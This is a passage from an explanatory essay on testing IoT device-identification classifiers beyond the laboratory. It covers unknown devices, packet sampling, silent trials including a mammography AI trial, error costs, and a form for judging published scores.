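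Suppose a home sends 1,000 flows, 600 from devices in the training data and 400 from phones and laptops, which are not in it. A classifier with 95% accuracy on known devices names 570 flows correctly and the other 430 incorrectly, so only 57% of its names are correct. It could leave a flow unnamed when its confidence is low. If this leaves 80% of the phone and laptop flows, half of the other errors and 10% of the correctly named flows unnamed, 84% of the remaining names are correct, but 57 flows that it had named correctly are now unnamed.

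Pashamokhtari and colleagues use a rule of this kind, accepting their forest's answer only if its score is relatively high compared with the average score of correct answers for that device in training. A threshold at the average can reject many correct answers, so anyone using such a rule should report the share of flows left unnamed as well as the accuracy. All 12 homes had the same 24 devices, so the study did not test the rule on unknown devices.

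Researchers at the University of Twente rebuilt a selection of published methods and tested them under three conditions that laboratory studies often leave out: traffic from devices outside the Internet of Things, changing user activity, and devices missing from the training data. They recorded the traffic in their own laboratory in 2024 and published it as *Evaluation data for "R+R"* (2025). Performance dropped significantly, and the methods could not distinguish known devices from unknown ones. That failure matters most for security, where an unexpected device is often the one to worry about. Because the tests still took place in a laboratory, they don't show how much worse the methods would do in homes.

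An approach by Azizi and colleagues may cope better, perhaps because it watches a device over a long period instead of judging one flow. They tested their fingerprints of network services on 13 known device types and 22 that were new to the system, and reported high precision and recall. All 35 types came from one laboratory.

### The quality of the input

Large networks often record only a sample of packets. If a router keeps one packet in 100 at random, the chance that it records any part of the plug's 17-packet exchange is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. When it does record part of the exchange, it keeps only one packet more than nine times out of ten, so the record has no measurable duration or gap between packets. A classifier trained on complete flows then receives values that were absent from its training data.

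Maali and colleagues could test only four of their nine methods on sampled traffic, because their software could not extract the features that the other five needed. With one packet in 100 sampled, LightGBM's score fell from 0.88 to 0.30 and the forest's from 0.87 to 0.29. Their reported average loss of 70% covers these two methods at three sampling rates and excludes the two neural networks, which did worse.

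The sampled recordings date from April 2024, well over a year after the idle training data. The same forest had already dropped to 0.37 after 12 months on complete traffic, so sampling may have added little to its loss. LightGBM scored 0.65 after 12 months, so its 0.30 on the sampled recordings is better evidence that sampling did harm. An unsampled test from the same month would have separated the effect of sampling from that of elapsed time. Nobody in the study trained a classifier on sampled traffic, so such traffic may still be useful.

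Maali and colleagues also treat sampling as a stand-in for packet loss, but a poor Wi-Fi link might lose 1% of packets, while sampling at one in 100 discards 99%. Taheri and Sengupta (2026), in *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies*, tested smaller faults by dropping, altering, reordering, duplicating and injecting packets. Their classifier uses locality-sensitive hashing, which turns similar inputs into similar short codes, and reached up to 99% accuracy. Faults that changed the overall structure of the traffic reduced its performance most.

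Faults can also distort flow records without changing a device's behaviour. Azizi and colleagues found that lost or late packets made the exporter close a record early, so one conversation appeared as several. They removed the extra records before their analysis. An operator whose system skips this step would record more and shorter flows from the same devices than the laboratory did.

### A live trial in breast screening

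Medical researchers sometimes run a classifier on live cases without letting it affect care. Device researchers rarely do this. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on both old examinations and live cases. In the old examinations, which covered 115,973 women from five British screening services and were mostly from 2015 and 2016, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

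Kelly and colleagues then connected the same system to two of the services, covering 12 sites, in the winter of 2023–24. The AI scored 9,266 new examinations while the clinics carried on as usual. They had set a threshold for each service from historical data. After about two weeks they reviewed the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

| Service | AI recall rate, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall rate, new threshold | First reader, same period |
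|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold met it at service 1, but at service 2 the recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

The AI still ranked examinations as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but the threshold from the retrospective study was wrong for the new data. Kelly and colleagues name several causes: newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become less likely to recall healthy women, and a different mix of cases.

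In the old data, the AI's recall rate was 10.9% on the newer model of one maker's machines, against 6.3% on the older model. Only 4,692 examinations, about 4% of the total, came from the newer machines, so they barely affected the average. The live recall rates were close to 10.9%. Scoring the old data separately for each machine model, and asking which machines the clinics would be using in 2023, might have prevented the surprise.

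A silent trial measures some things much faster than others. The first period at service 1 covered 1,358 examinations, enough to estimate the 11.3% figure to within about two percentage points. The whole trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, so if the AI caught 90% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The trial also could not show how radiologists would respond to the AI's advice, because they never received it.

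Setting a new threshold is not always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three models of machine. With the same threshold for all machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of the examinations from the Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. Separate thresholds cut the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but on the Philips machines the AI still caught only 77% of cancers, compared with 94% for the radiologists. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same examinations, so these figures probably overstate the AI's performance slightly. They suggest that a clinic may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

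### The cost of errors

Any choice of threshold gives missed cases and false alarms a relative weight, even if nobody states it. Blum and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which makes a percentage point of one worth a point of the other. Their data had 130 cancers and 22,543 women without cancer, so a point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and a point of specificity is about 225 healthy women. Under this rule, one missed cancer counts the same as about 173 false alarms, and a screening programme might well choose a different ratio.

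The same holds for a router that isolates a camera with a security flaw. Suppose 500 of a provider's 10,000 homes have that camera, and the classifier recognises it in 95% of them but wrongly finds it in 1% of the other homes. The provider protects 475 homes and cuts off a harmless device in 95. Macro F1 would be the same if the provider only emailed an update notice to those homes, but 95 mistaken emails are a small nuisance, while even a few mistakes are too many if the device cut off is someone's medical alarm.

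### For and against test beds

Maali and colleagues defend laboratory testing because it lets researchers change one condition at a time, repeat the experiment and avoid collecting data about people's private lives. Traffic from real homes contains influences that nobody recorded. They also argue that clean laboratory conditions give an upper bound on how well a classifier will do elsewhere.

Control is the strongest of these arguments, but it holds only if the laboratory uses that control. In their own study, activity, site and date changed together, a fault Brunswik criticised in designs that artificially link variables. It is reasonable to expect laboratory performance to be an upper bound on performance in real use, but this is not certain. A home with six very different devices may be an easier problem than a laboratory with 90, several of them from the same maker.

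The case against test beds is that mostly idle devices don't reproduce how people use devices at home. Even the active recordings in the British laboratory, with about 20 visits a day, are unlike a family's use of its devices in an evening. Pashamokhtari and colleagues add that laboratory data may be artificially clean and that a single laboratory may not represent thousands of homes.

A laboratory is the better place to find out why a classifier's score fell, because researchers can hold back an update or switch off one device. But they need data from homes to learn how high the score will be there.

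### Mixed designs

The simplest way to compare test conditions with real use is to record the same device models in a laboratory and at a second site. *IoT network traffic flow datasets and encoder models* contains about 16.5 million flow records from 2025, covering 18 device types in a university laboratory and ten of the same types in a second deployment. The second deployment had a different network layout, background traffic and user activity. A researcher can train a classifier on the laboratory data and test it on the other site's data. Because several conditions change together, this measures the total loss in performance but does not identify its cause.

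Researchers can also combine a labelled test bed with unlabelled live traffic. They train the classifier in the laboratory, run it on traffic from real homes, and compare the share of low-confidence answers and the range of each feature with the laboratory's values. This shows how unusual the home traffic is, but not how many classifications are wrong, because the classifier often identifies unusual flows correctly.

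A small random sample of labels fills that gap. If 300 out of 400 checked flows have the right name, accuracy is about 75%, give or take four points. Because flows from one home resemble each other, four flows from each of 100 homes give a much more precise estimate than 100 flows from each of four. Householders can supply the labels. Pashamokhtari and colleagues mention IoT Inspector, a program people install at home and use to label their own devices. People sometimes mislabel a device, so the team should check some answers, for example against a photograph of the product label.

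A silent run is the last step before use. The classifier identifies devices on live routers and records the results, but nothing acts on them. Within days, the team can compare how often each device name appears with what it knows about sales or volunteers' homes. If 30% of homes appear to have a printer that hardly anyone bought, the team has found a problem before disconnecting anyone.

### A form for judging a published score

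The form starts with a named use, because a score can be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another. In this example, an internet provider wants to identify devices in its customers' homes for the next year. The table applies the form to GeMID's F1 of 0.776 between laboratories and to the accuracy of 0.818 that Pashamokhtari and colleagues reached in unseen homes with a forest trained on five other homes.

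| Condition | Question | GeMID, 0.776 | Forest from five homes, 0.818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long after training was the test? | Not met: no later test | Partly met: up to 17 days |
| Place | Was the test site absent from training? | Partly met: another laboratory | Met: seven other homes |
| User activity | Did people use the devices normally? | Not met: scripted use, idle traffic left out | Met: ordinary households |
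| Unknown classes | Did the test include devices absent from training? | Not met | Not met |
| Class shares | Did each device appear as often as in use? | Not met: 70 examples of a cooker at one site, 15,000 at the other | Partly met: real use, but the same 24 devices in every home |
| Quality of the input | Did the data come from the operator's own kind of equipment? | Not met: needs full packet headers | Partly met: flow records made from complete packet captures |
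| Cost of errors | Does the score weigh errors as the user would? | Not met: every device counts equally | Not met: every device type counts equally |

Each entry needs supporting evidence, because "partly met" could otherwise mean almost anything. An empty cell means the paper does not give the information, and a careful reader counts it as not met. The entries should not be added up, because some conditions matter less for some uses. For a provider that retrains every two weeks, 17 days is long enough, and the missing year hardly matters.

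The last line of the form states the claim, including its conditions. GeMID's score supports this claim: "A forest trained on devices in use in one laboratory identified the same models in a laboratory in another country with a mean F1 of 0.78, and with F1 for single devices ranging from 0.05 to above 0.99." The claim for the forest trained on five homes would be: "In homes that contributed no training data, the forest identified 24 known device types with an average accuracy of 0.82 during the 17 days after training." A provider could reasonably plan a silent trial based on the second claim, but it could not promise customers 82% accuracy, because their homes also contain phones, laptops and devices that the forest was not trained on.
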